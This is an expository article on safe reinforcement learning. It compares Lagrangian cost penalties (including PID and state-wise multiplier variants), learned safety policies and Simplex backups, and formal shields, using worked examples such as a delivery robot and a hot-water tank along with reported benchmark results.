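# Separate safety policies in reinforcement learning, compared with Lagrangian penalties and shields

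## Cost limits in reinforcement learning and three ways to meet them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as the program that controls a robot, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second quantity, cost, which measures something the designers want to keep low, such as collisions, falls, motor wear or excessive drug doses. The agent must earn as much reward as possible while keeping its cost under a limit. The two aims often conflict, since a car that drives faster arrives sooner but also crashes more. Researchers have tried to reconcile them by training a single policy to balance both, by checking the policy's actions before they take effect, and by training a second policy that deals only with safety.

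### Reward, value and cost

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. One step later, it receives a number, called the reward, and enters a new state. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines a policy as the rule the agent uses to select actions, which assigns a probability to each action available in each state. The return is the sum of future rewards. Researchers usually discount this sum by multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step it arrives after the next reward. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps after the next one counts as 8.1. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks with no fixed end, and a larger γ gives more weight to later rewards.

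A value function gives the expected return from a state if the agent follows a particular policy from there on. An action-value function does the same for a state and a first action. The agent has to estimate these values from experience. In the actor-critic architecture, the actor is the policy and the critic is the learned estimate of value. When an action leads to a state with a higher estimated value than the previous one, training makes that action more likely. The policy therefore gets feedback at every step, even if the outcome that matters comes much later.

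*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Gu, Yang and colleagues, defines cost value functions by replacing reward with cost in the usual definition. A cost critic is a learned estimate of such a function. It takes a state and a proposed action and returns the expected cost from then on, or the probability of a violation. Looking ahead matters because a collision usually becomes unavoidable some time before it happens, while the immediate cost is still zero.

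The standard model of the whole problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit to work by Eitan Altman in 1999. "Markov" means that the present state carries all the information the past could offer about what happens next. The model consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward r, a cost c and a limit d. The task is to find the policy π that solves:

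maximise J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

E stands for the average over everything random, including the policy's own choices. A problem may have several costs, each with its own limit. If there are few states and actions and the designer knows the transition probabilities, a linear program finds the best policy exactly. Robotics problems rarely meet either condition, so practical methods learn an approximate solution from experience.

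### What a limit can require

An expected-cost limit, as in the formula above, allows some violations. Suppose each collision has a cost of 1, d is 0.25 and there is no discounting. A policy that collides once in every fourth episode meets the limit exactly. A policy that collides 25 times in one episode out of a hundred and never in the other 99 also meets it, because both policies average 0.25 collisions per episode.

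A limit on the probability of violation can. It bounds the chance that an episode contains any unsafe state at all, and on that measure the two policies score 25% and 1%. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain that such limits are hard to optimise directly. Some researchers therefore substitute a quantity that is easier to handle, through the inequality

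P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps].

A policy that keeps the expected number of unsafe steps below δ also keeps the probability of violation below δ, but limiting the count can be much stricter than limiting the probability. A policy with 25 collisions in one episode out of a hundred and none in the rest has a violation probability of 0.01 but an expected count of 0.25, so a limit of 0.05 would reject it if applied to the count and accept it if applied to the probability. The two quantities are equal when the first violation ends the episode, because an episode can then contain at most one. Kushwaha and colleagues use this to express a failure probability as an ordinary expected cost, apart from the effect of discounting.

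A state-wise limit is stricter because it has to hold at every step. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot holding a glass, which it may release only when the glass stands on a stable surface. A low average cost over many episodes does not make up for one broken glass. Formally, this is an extreme case of the CMDP in which cost is never negative and d is zero, so a policy meets the limit only if, with probability one, it incurs no cost. The phrase "at every step" can be ambiguous, since Wachi and colleagues also list a formulation that bounds the average cost of each step separately, and a policy can satisfy that while still exceeding the limit in some episodes.

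Meeting a state-wise limit requires looking ahead. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) work with a ground rover whose emergency manoeuvre is to brake as hard as it can. Its stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a is its maximum deceleration. At 4 metres per second and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, that is 4 metres. A rover heading towards a wall 3 metres away at that speed has not yet violated the limit, but it cannot brake in time. If it cannot steer away either, it has left the feasible set, which is the set of states from which some policy can avoid violation for ever. A check based only on the present state would detect the problem too late.

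Methods also differ in when the limit starts to apply. Zhao and colleagues separate methods that are safe after convergence, where the finished policy respects the limit, from methods that are safe during training, where every intermediate policy must respect it too. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) set the harder requirement, C(πₙ) ≤ d for the policy πₙ of every training episode n, and note that many CMDP algorithms offer safety only at convergence. Safety at convergence may be enough for a policy that learns in a simulator, where a crash damages nothing, but it is not enough for one that learns on real hardware.

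To keep an agent safe during training, the designer must know something about the environment in advance, because an agent with no information cannot certify any action as safe, including its first. Vignola and colleagues supply a rough model of the dynamics with a known bound on its error. They also assume that at least one policy stays below the limit, with a margin to spare, under all the dynamics the model allows. Their requirement concerns expected cost, so training can count as safe even though a single episode may exceed d. Zhao and colleagues note that the stricter methods confine exploration to a smaller part of the state space, so these methods also tend to learn from less varied experience.

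### A choice between two routes

A one-decision example shows what an expected-cost limit permits. A delivery robot can take a fast route, which earns 10 at a cost of 1, or a slow route, which earns 6 at a cost of 0. The expected-cost limit is 0.25. If the robot takes the fast route with probability p, its expected return is 10p + 6(1 − p), or 6 + 4p, and its expected cost is p. Return rises with p, so the best policy takes the fast route a quarter of the time, the most the limit allows, and earns 7 on average.

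The best policy has to randomise because of the cost limit. Without a limit, some optimal policy always picks a single action in each state, as OpenAI's online introduction to the field, *Part 1*, explains. Here, that policy would always take the fast route, for a return of 10. Under the limit, the only policy that stays within budget without randomising is the one that always takes the slow route. Kushwaha and colleagues link the need for randomised policies to problems with several constraints, but one constraint is enough to create it.

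Suppose that a safety rule blocks the fast route every time. The robot earns 6 and leaves its budget of 0.25 unused. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the cost stands for. If it is a toll, or wear on the wheels, the owner has needlessly lost a seventh of the attainable return. If it is a collision with a pedestrian, nobody would accept one on every fourth trip, and the expected-cost limit was the wrong choice. Under a state-wise limit, 6 is the best possible return, so the blocking rule is optimal. When comparing methods, it is unfair to mark down a filter for leaving a budget unspent when its purpose was to prevent every violation, or to blame a policy for violations that its limit allowed.

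### Where each design places the conflict

The Lagrangian method trains a single policy to maximise reward minus λ times cost, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm raises λ while the policy exceeds its cost limit and lowers it while the policy is below the limit. In the route example, the two choices tie at λ = 4, when the fast route is worth 10 − 4 = 6. Because reward and cost conflict within the policy's own training objective, each update is a compromise between them at the current λ. Nothing has to intervene once the policy is in use, and in principle the policy can use all the cost its limit allows. However, the policy may exceed the limit until λ settles, and even afterwards the basic method controls only the average cost.

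A safety filter checks each proposed action before execution and may change it. A shield does this using a model or a formal specification of what is safe, while a safety layer moves an unsafe action to the nearest one that a simple model judges safe. The filter sits between the environment and a task policy, which pursues reward and may propose dangerous actions. The designer settles the conflict between reward and safety in advance, so an action that the model classes as unsafe is never executed, however much reward it would bring. A filter built from a model can protect the agent from the first step of training, but only if the model is right. Zhao and colleagues find that filters using control barrier functions, which are mathematical conditions that keep a system inside a safe region, need a good deal of prior knowledge about the environment, which in many cases nobody has.

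The third design trains a safety policy alongside the task policy. The safety policy learns to reduce cost, and depending on the system it either takes over completely when risk is high or adjusts the actions that the task policy proposes. Each policy can then be trained for a single aim, and the balance between the two aims depends on the rule for how far the safety policy may override the task policy, such as a threshold on the cost critic's estimate. In the example, the robot always takes the slow route if the threshold is very low, and always takes the fast route and breaks the limit if it is high. The designer no longer needs a model of the environment, but the protection depends on how well the system has learned. Zhao and colleagues describe a related method, the Unrolling Safety Layer, which has no second policy and instead shifts each proposed action step by step until a learned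 critic estimates that its cost is below the limit. It reached zero violations after training on a range of benchmarks, but a formal guarantee would require a perfect critic, which is hard to establish.

This division of labour appeared earlier in control engineering, in the Simplex architecture. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, presented it as a way to upgrade a control system safely while it runs. A high-performance controller that has not been fully verified normally controls the system, and a decision module switches to a simpler, trusted controller before the system leaves the region from which the trusted one can recover. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of the Boeing 777, which backs up its sophisticated flight controller with one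 based on the long-proven control laws of the 747. Recent work such as *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) refines the switching rule, and *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) considers controllers trained by reinforcement learning for the high-performance role.

The trusted controller in Simplex is verified, whereas a safety policy is learned and so lacks the same guarantee. With either one as the backup, someone has to decide what the task policy should learn when the backup overrides it during training. Phan and colleagues tested two approaches on an inverted pendulum, a standard balancing problem, using two common learning algorithms and a million training steps for each. In the first approach, the backup replaced every unrecoverable action, and the learner trained on the backup's action.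 In the second, the learner trained on its own rejected action with a large penalty, and the backup then brought the episode to a safe end.

The researchers then ran the trained controllers from 1,000 random starting states, with no backup to rescue them. Those that had learned from the backup's actions produced an unrecoverable action in every test run, while those that had learned from penalised proposals never did. The two versions differed in which action the learner saw, in the penalty and in how the episode ended, so the experiment does not isolate the cause. Still, it gives a reason not to assume that a task policy will learn safe behaviour just by training with a system that corrects its actions.

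## Lagrangian methods, which put an adjustable price on cost

A Lagrangian method replaces the cost limit with a penalty of λ per unit of cost. The idea comes from constrained optimisation and is much older than reinforcement learning. The method is the standard baseline in safe reinforcement learning because it requires few changes to an ordinary learning algorithm.

### From a limit to a price

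The Lagrangian combines the expected return J(π) and the limit on expected cost, C(π) ≤ d, in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Suppose an opponent chooses λ to make L as low as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, C(π) − d is positive and the opponent can push L down without bound by raising λ. If the policy respects the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves J(π). The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the solution of the original problem. A Lagrangian method reverses the order of the two choices and solves the dual problem:

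minimise over λ ≥ 0 the value of max L(π, λ) over all policies π.

The reversal helps because the inner maximisation is ordinary reinforcement learning. Once λ is fixed, λd does not depend on the policy, and J(π) − λC(π) is the expected discounted sum of r − λc, which any standard algorithm can maximise. The outer problem has one variable, a multiplier λ, for each cost limit.

For the delivery robot, which takes the fast route with probability p, the Lagrangian is

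L = 6 + 4p − λ(p − 0.25) = 6 + 0.25λ + (4 − λ)p.

If λ is below 4, the factor in front of p is positive, so the best choice is p = 1 and L equals 10 − 0.75λ. If λ is above 4, the best choice is p = 0 and L equals 6 + 0.25λ. The first expression falls as λ rises and the second grows, so the minimum is at λ = 4, where both equal 7. This is also the return of the best policy that meets the limit. But at λ = 4, p drops out of the expression, so L is 7 however often the policy takes the fast route. Solving the dual problem therefore gives the right λ and the right return, but no reason to prefer p = 0.25 to p = 1, whose expected cost is four times the limit.

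### One training cycle

The most common version for neural networks is PPO-Lagrangian. It builds on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that restricts how far one update can move the policy. The current policy first acts for a batch of episodes while the algorithm records reward and cost at each step. From this batch the algorithm estimates the average cost of an episode, along with how much better or worse each action turned out than the critics had predicted. It then updates the policy to make actions with a high value of reward minus λ times cost more likely. Finally it updates the multiplier:

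λ ← max(0, λ + K(C − d)),

where K is a step size. With a limit of 25 and K = 0.01, a batch that averages a cost of 40 raises λ by 0.15, and one that averages 15 lowers it by 0.1. The next cycle begins with the new policy and the new λ.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes two implementation details that matter in practice. The first is to train separate critics for reward and cost, because a single critic of r − λc would be out of date whenever λ changed. The second is to divide the policy's objective by 1 + λ, so that at λ = 4, reward has a weight of 1/5 and cost has a weight of 4/5. Without this division, a large λ would make each policy update too large and could destabilise learning.

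### Why cost oscillates

The update rule makes λ a running total of past excess cost, so a penalty has to build up before it can have its full effect. If the delivery robot, with K = 1, adopts the best policy for the current λ in each cycle and chooses the fast route in a tie, it takes the fast route for the first six cycles while λ climbs from 0 to 4.5 in steps of 0.75. It then switches to the slow route, and λ falls to 4 after two cycles. From then on, the robot alternates between one fast cycle, which raises λ to 4.75, and three slow cycles, which bring it back to 4. Over these four cycles, cost averages exactly 0.25 and return averages 7, although the robot never uses the correct mixed policy.

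A neural network changes gradually, which adds a further delay. When cost is above the limit but falling, λ keeps rising until cost reaches the limit, so the penalty is highest just as cost gets there. Cost therefore continues to fall below the limit, and λ starts to fall too. λ is lowest when cost has climbed back to the limit, so cost then rises above it again. Stooke and colleagues observed this quarter-cycle delay between cost and λ in their training runs.

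A simplified model gives the same behaviour. Let e be the excess cost and λ* the correct price, and suppose that cost falls at a rate proportional to how far λ exceeds λ*. Then

e′ = −k(λ − λ*) and λ′ = Ke,

where a prime marks the rate of change and k measures how strongly the policy responds. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives e″ = −kKe, the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring, which swings for ever. Real training usually has some friction. In an analysis from 1988 that Stooke and colleagues extend, Platt and Barr showed that the curvature of the objective and the constraint can damp the swings, and that the process converges if the damping is positive in every direction.

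The convergence proofs for reinforcement learning do not remove the problem either, because they have relied on λ changing more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that this slow change allows many violations before the penalty takes full effect.

### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues proposed their remedy in 2020, after recognising the ordinary λ update as integral control. This is one part of the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which engineers use to hold a quantity such as temperature or speed at a chosen value. They added the other two parts:

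λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂).

Δ is the current excess cost, C − d. I is the running total of that excess, which cannot go below zero, and ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous cycle, which counts as zero if cost has fallen. Each term has its own gain, a constant that sets its strength. With the gains K_P and K_D set to zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary Lagrangian method.

The proportional term raises the penalty as soon as cost exceeds the limit and removes the increase as soon as the excess disappears. In the spring model, it changes the equation to e″ = −kK_I·e − kK_P·e′, where the new term acts as friction. The integral term holds λ at its long-run level. The delivery robot needs λ = 4 even when its cost is steady at the limit, where the other two terms are zero. The derivative term raises the penalty while cost is still climbing, so it can act before cost reaches the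 limit. It ignores falls in cost, so it doesn't slow a recovery.

The tests used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move around an arena to reach goals or press buttons. Touching a hazard incurs cost but does not necessarily slow the robot, and hazards often lie on the way to the goal. The robots range from the simple Point to Doggo, which has four legs and 12 joints. With the ordinary method, cost oscillated or overshot the limit in most of the environments. On a Doggo button task, a proportional term damped the oscillations at all four cost limits tried, from 50 to 200. A derivative term removed the remaining overshoot on the same task.

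The simpler remedy of speeding up the ordinary update with a larger K_I removed the oscillations on a Doggo goal task with a limit of 50, but it also reduced the return. Results on the button task explain why. A fast integral update made λ swing between extremes, which left the policy little chance to learn about reward. Adding the proportional term kept λ fairly steady and the return high over a wide range of K_I. For values of K_I below 0.1, it also lowered the total excess cost incurred during training in all four environments where this was compared. At the time, these were the best results on the benchmark.

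The correct λ also depends on the units of reward. If every reward in the route example were ten times larger, the routes would tie at λ = 40, and λ would adjust too slowly with gains chosen for the original problem. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescaled the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. After this change, multiplying or dividing all rewards by 10 barely changed the course of learning.

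Later comparisons have been less favourable to PID. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compared PPO-Lagrangian with its PID version on nine tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, using a cost limit of 25 and five random seeds. The PID version got more reward on all five locomotion tasks, though only slightly more on two of them. On Hopper, a task with a one-legged robot, it scored 1,579 against 607 for PPO-Lagrangian. It got less reward on all four navigation tasks. On PointGoal it scored 6.4 against 21.8, with an average cost of 25.1 against 22.0. PID control has three gains to set, so part of this difference may come from gains that suited the locomotion tasks better than the navigation tasks.

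Belouadah and colleagues' own method, Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO), keeps the ordinary λ and adds an extra penalty while the policy is over the limit. This penalty grows with the excess, as a proportional term does, but the algorithm also divides it by the squared length of the cost gradient. The correction is therefore weaker where a small change in the policy alters cost sharply. CSPO had the highest return among the methods that met the limit on all four navigation tasks, with 23.8 on PointGoal. On the HalfCheetah running task, however, it scored 2,008 against 2,798 for PID.

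### When the right price does not give the right policy

Better control of λ helps only if some value of λ leads to the solution. The optimal value of the dual problem is never below the best return under the limit, and the difference between the two is the duality gap. In the route example, both are 7, so the gap is zero. In other optimisation problems the gap can be positive, and then no value of λ gives the constrained optimum. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019), by Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, proved that the gap is zero for constrained reinforcement learning, even though the problem is not convex in the policy.

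Mixing policies gives an intuition for this result. If an agent tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose between two policies, its expected return and cost are halfway between theirs. A biased coin can reach any other point on the line segment joining them. The curve of best attainable return against allowed cost therefore never falls below the line segment joining any two of its points. At any point except the curve's ends, some straight line touches it from above, and the slope of that line is the price λ. In the route example, the curve is a straight line with a slope of 4.

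The theorem assumes Slater's condition, as a referee notes in the reviews that NeurIPS published with the paper (2019). This means that some policy must have an expected cost strictly below the limit. The delivery robot has such a policy, since the slow route has a cost of 0 and the limit is 0.25. No policy can meet the condition when a state-wise limit is written as d = 0, because cost is never negative. The ordinary update also fails in this case because C − d is never negative, so λ can rise but never fall.

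For neural networks, Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is close to zero if the network can represent a rich enough set of policies, but they caution that a zero gap does not make every problem solvable in practice. Uncertainty about the environment can make the gap positive again. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the gap is positive when a transition probability is known only to lie within a range. The gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

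*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), published by the same four researchers two years after the theorem, describes a problem that no choice of Lagrange multipliers can solve. An agent monitors two places, R₁ and R₂. It must spend at least a third of its time in each, and otherwise as much time as possible in R₀. From R₀ it can go to R₁ or R₂, and from either of those it can stay or return to R₀. The best policy chooses between the two available actions with equal probability everywhere, so the agent spends a third of its time in each place.

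The Lagrangian gives the agent 1 for each step in R₀, λ₁ for each step in R₁ and λ₂ for each step in R₂, apart from a constant. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent returns to R₀ at every opportunity and spends half its time there. If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, it settles in R₁. If λ₂ is above 1 and larger than λ₁, it settles in R₂. When both multipliers equal 1, every step is worth the same, so the best policy ties with every other policy.

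The theorem and the counterexample are compatible because the theorem concerns the value of the best policy, while the counterexample concerns how to find that policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, at the optimal multiplier, the best constrained policies are always among those that maximise the Lagrangian, but other policies can maximise it too. There must be a tie whenever the constrained solution has to randomise. With λ fixed, the problem is an ordinary one without constraints, which always has a deterministic solution, so at least one deterministic policy ties with the random one. The delivery robot at λ = 4 is an example.

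Continuing to adjust λ does give a guarantee, but only for the whole sequence of actions. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues assume that some policy meets every requirement with a margin, that rewards are bounded, and that the measurements used to update λ are unbiased. Under these assumptions, if the agent keeps acting on the best policy for the current λ, its long-run averages satisfy the requirements with probability one. Its average return is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where η is the step size and B bounds how far a single step's reward can be from its requirement. In the route example with a step size of 1, B is 0.75, so the bound allows a shortfall of about 0.28. The repeating pattern of one fast and three slow trips has no shortfall. But if the designer stops training and keeps the latest policy, the robot will always take the fast route or always take the slow one.

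### Adding the multiplier to the state

To fix this, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose that λ keep changing after training. Their policy takes two inputs, the state of the environment and the current λ. During training, the algorithm samples many values of λ, without updating λ, and trains the policy to behave as well as possible for each. In use, λ starts at zero and the agent updates it at regular intervals according to how far it has fallen short of its requirements, so λ acts as a memory of past shortfalls. When the agent has neglected R₁ for some time, λ₁ rises above 1 and the policy sends the agent there until the shortfall shrinks.

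In the monitoring problem, the policy with λ as an input switched between never staying in R₁ and always staying there. Neither behaviour alone meets the requirement, but the time spent in R₁ averaged one third. The researchers compared this with an ordinary primal-dual method, in which one policy without λ as an input keeps learning as λ changes. That policy also met the requirement on average, but it switched only after long delays because it had to relearn the appropriate behaviour each time. In one stretch of training, λ₁ crossed 1 after about 382,000 rollouts of ten steps each, but the policy did not switch until about 390,000. The policy with λ as an input had already learned both behaviours, so it switched immediately.

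A harder version required the agent to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square area. After a million training iterations, the policy met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

This approach suits a budget that really is an average, such as energy use or wear. The agent must be able to measure its cost after deployment, which is easy for energy but much harder for the risk of a near miss. The agent can also exceed the budget for a while and compensate later. In the earlier route example, a robot that starts with λ = 0 would take the fast route on its first six trips. Alternatively, averaging the policies from all stages of training gives the same long-run behaviour. With neural networks, however, averaging the weights does not average the policies, and storing every network is impractical.

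### How sensitive the result is to λ

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of λ matters in practice on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In four tasks a Point robot navigates around hazards, and in the other four a simulated walker or runner has to move forward quickly without exceeding a speed limit. For each task they trained PPO with 25 fixed values of λ, spaced logarithmically from 0.1 to 10, and plotted return against cost. They then picked the fixed value that best matched each of two cost limits and compared it with two automatic updates of λ, the ordinary one (which they call gradient ascent) and a PID version. The study took 2,480 training runs, with ten random seeds per setting and 35 million steps per run.

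The return-cost curves varied widely in shape. On the Circle task, return dropped sharply when the allowed cost fell below about 20, but rose little when it went above 20. On the Button task, the slope was nearly constant, which is awkward for a Lagrangian method because the slope corresponds to the price. On a straight stretch, as in the route example, one value of λ fits a whole range of costs, and a small change in λ can move the policy from one end of the range to the other. On the Hopper task, the curve was steep below 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. By the mixing argument, the true best curve cannot get steeper as cost rises, so some of that shape probably comes from imperfect training or from the smoothing the researchers applied.

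The eight tasks and two cost limits gave 16 comparisons. In seven of these, the ordinary update had the best return among the methods whose average cost met the limit. PID did in six and the fixed λ in two, and in the remaining one no method met the limit. The ordinary update exceeded the limit in four comparisons, and PID and the fixed λ in seven each. The table shows a selection, with average return followed by average cost over the last 5% of training.

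| Task and cost limit | Fixed λ | Ordinary update | PID update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle, 25 | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |
| Point Goal, 10 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / 27.5 |
| Point Goal, 25 | 23.8 / 25.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 |
| Hopper, 25 | 1,292 / 6.3 | 1,683 / 24.5 | 1,444 / 26.6 |
| HalfCheetah, 400 | 4,089 / 284 | 2,940 / 315 | 3,366 / 387 |

Even the fixed multipliers missed the target in both directions, although the researchers had chosen each one after seeing a full sweep of results. The cost was 4.8 against a limit of 25 on Circle, and 429 against a limit of 400 on Hopper. Spoor and colleagues attribute some of these errors to smoothing. Costs also varied widely between seeds. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 400, the fixed multiplier gave an average cost of 284 with a standard deviation of 428, so some runs went far over the limit even though the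 average was within it. The researchers ask whether practitioners should train against a stricter limit than the one they need.

The study is weaker evidence about PID control. Spoor and colleagues tested only one PID setting, with no derivative term and a proportional gain of 0.0001. At that gain, an excess cost of 10 adds only 0.001 to λ, which is tiny when useful multipliers lie between 0.1 and 10. Their PID update was therefore close to a slow version of the ordinary one, whereas Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1 in their main comparisons. Averaging over the last 5% of training can also hide violations, because a policy that swings above and below the limit can have an acceptable average even when the final policy exceeds the limit.

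### A separate price for each state

A single λ gives cost the same weight everywhere, whether the robot is on an empty stretch of floor or beside a hazard. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that this tends to make a policy too cautious in safe places and too bold in dangerous ones. A state-wise limit sets a separate condition for each state, so in principle each state needs its own multiplier. Because a robot can be in infinitely many states, an earlier method, Feasible Actor-Critic, trained a neural network to produce λ(x) for any state x.

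That network made the oscillations worse. When training raises the multiplier at a hazard, the network also raises it in similar states nearby, some of which are safe. When the policy starts to avoid a dangerous area, the network gets fewer training examples from it and can unlearn a penalty that was justified. Zhang and colleagues' solution, the augmented Lagrangian multiplier network (ALaM), uses a cost critic F(x) to estimate the discounted number of future violations from state x. If F(x) is zero, the current policy never violates the limit from that state.

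ALaM first adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation, multiplied by a factor ρ. Suppose λ(x) is 0.5, ρ is 2 and F(x) exceeds its permitted value by 0.3. The ordinary Lagrangian would weight cost in that state by 0.5 until the next update of λ. The squared penalty immediately raises the weight to 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.1, so the policy responds before λ(x) has increased. If violations remain large, the algorithm gradually raises ρ, up to a maximum of 5.

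ALaM also changes how the multiplier network learns. Earlier methods moved the network's weights in the direction that raised λ where there were violations, but a step in the weights can change λ(x) by the wrong amount in a given state. ALaM calculates what λ(x) should be next (1.1 in the example) and trains the network to output that value. When the researchers replaced only this step with the earlier kind of update, training oscillated more and the results were worse.

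Zhang and colleagues combined ALaM with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that can learn from stored experience, and tested it on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each. Averaged over the tasks, their method had the best combination of return and cost. Versions of SAC with a single ordinary multiplier, or with the earlier multiplier network, oscillated strongly. PID control and an existing squared-penalty method reduced the oscillations but often lowered return. The learned multipliers also made physical sense, because λ(x) increased around an obstacle as the robot's speed rose and it needed a longer distance to brake.

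ALaM has a proof that its multipliers converge and that its policies approach the best one that satisfies the limit in every state. The proof assumes that the algorithm solves each policy update exactly, that the networks can represent the required functions exactly, and that return is concave and future cost convex in the policy. Neural network policies generally do not meet the last condition, so the evidence for ALaM is mainly experimental.

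In those experiments, Zhang and colleagues also loosened the theory's strict limit to avoid overly cautious policies, allowing F(x) to reach 0.1 by default. With their discount factor of 0.99, a single certain violation 230 steps ahead contributes just under 0.1, so it would be allowed. The tolerance also lets the multipliers fall, which they could not do if the permitted value were zero. ALaM does not guarantee that no violation will ever occur.

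### What the designer has to supply

A Lagrangian method requires the designer to supply only a cost signal and a limit, and the algorithm estimates everything else from the agent's experience. It needs no model of how the robot moves, no formal description of the safe states and no backup controller. This makes it practical for tasks such as those in Safety Gym, where the robot senses hazards only coarsely and nobody has specified which combinations of position and speed are safe. Multipliers can also be part of larger systems such as SEditor, in which a second policy adjusts every action.

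The method can also use allowed cost that a blocking rule would leave unused. In Spoor and colleagues' study, the ordinary update finished with an average cost of 9.6 against a limit of 10 on Circle, and 24.5 against a limit of 25 on Hopper.

After training, the robot needs only the policy network to choose actions. It no longer uses the critics or the multiplier, even when the multiplier is a network, as in ALaM. No second calculation delays its response, and no filter overrides its actions. The method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues is an exception because it has to keep measuring cost and updating λ. But this lets its requirements change without retraining, because the policy has already learned how to act at each value of λ. A PPO-Lagrangian policy has a balance between reward and cost fixed in its weights, and if it proposes a dangerous action in a situation it never encountered in training,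 the robot carries that action out.

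## Shields and safety layers, which block or correct unsafe actions

With a shield or a safety layer, the main difficulty is building the check on the policy's actions rather than training the policy. The check has to detect danger early enough to avoid it, and it should allow harmless actions, because blocking them may reduce reward.

### Solving a safety game in advance

Shields came to reinforcement learning from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute a shield before training starts, using a specification of what must never happen and a rough model of the environment.

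The running example is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. Water leaves it at between 0 and 1 litre per second, and enters at between 1 and 2 litres per second while the inlet valve is open. The agent opens and closes the valve. It has to learn which water levels keep the heater's energy use low, because the designer does not know how energy use depends on the level. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change to limit wear.

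The designer first writes these requirements in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". The limits on the water level are G(level > 0) and G(level < 100). The rule for closing the valve is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

Shields can enforce only safety specifications, whose violations always show up after a finite number of steps. For example, a valve that has just closed must stay closed for two more steps, and one that has just opened must stay open for two more. "The tank must be full at some point" is not a safety specification, because however long the tank has stayed half empty, it might still fill up later.

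Next, the designer supplies an abstraction, a simplified model with a finite number of states. It must allow everything the real environment can do, and it may allow more. For the tank, it includes the ranges of inflow and outflow but no probabilities. It leaves out the heater, which doesn't affect overflow.

An algorithm then combines the specification and the abstraction into a game between the system, which sets the valve, and the environment, which chooses the flows. The system wins if the game never reaches an unsafe state. The tank's game has 602 states. The standard algorithm for solving such a game works backwards from the unsafe states. It marks them as lost, then marks any state where every available action could lead to a lost state, and repeats this until there are no new states to mark. The remaining states form the winning region. This is a cautious version of the feasible set,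 since it guards against every outcome the abstraction allows, however unlikely.

During training and use, the shield permits only actions that lead to the winning region whatever the environment does next. In the tank, the agent cannot open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Opening it commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, which could raise the level from 94 litres to 100 if nobody draws water. When the level is very low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres. Between these limits, the agent is free to learn which levels save energy.

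Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then violate the specification. How much it blocks therefore depends on how precise the model is. If the actual inflow never exceeds 1.2 litres per second, opening the valve at 96 litres would be harmless, but a shield that allows for 2 litres per second still blocks it. If the inflow reached 3 litres per second, the same shield would let the valve open at 93 litres, which could flood the tank. The proof does not cover that case, because the game counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the system.

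A preemptive shield acts before the agent chooses, giving it a list of permitted actions. A post-posed shield acts after the agent proposes an action and replaces it if it is unsafe, so it also works with a finished policy that was not designed for a shield. The agent can also give a post-posed shield a ranking of actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. During training, the designer can penalize the agent for a rejected proposal or assign the proposal the reward that the replacement earned. With either method, the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield in place after training.

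### Correcting continuous actions

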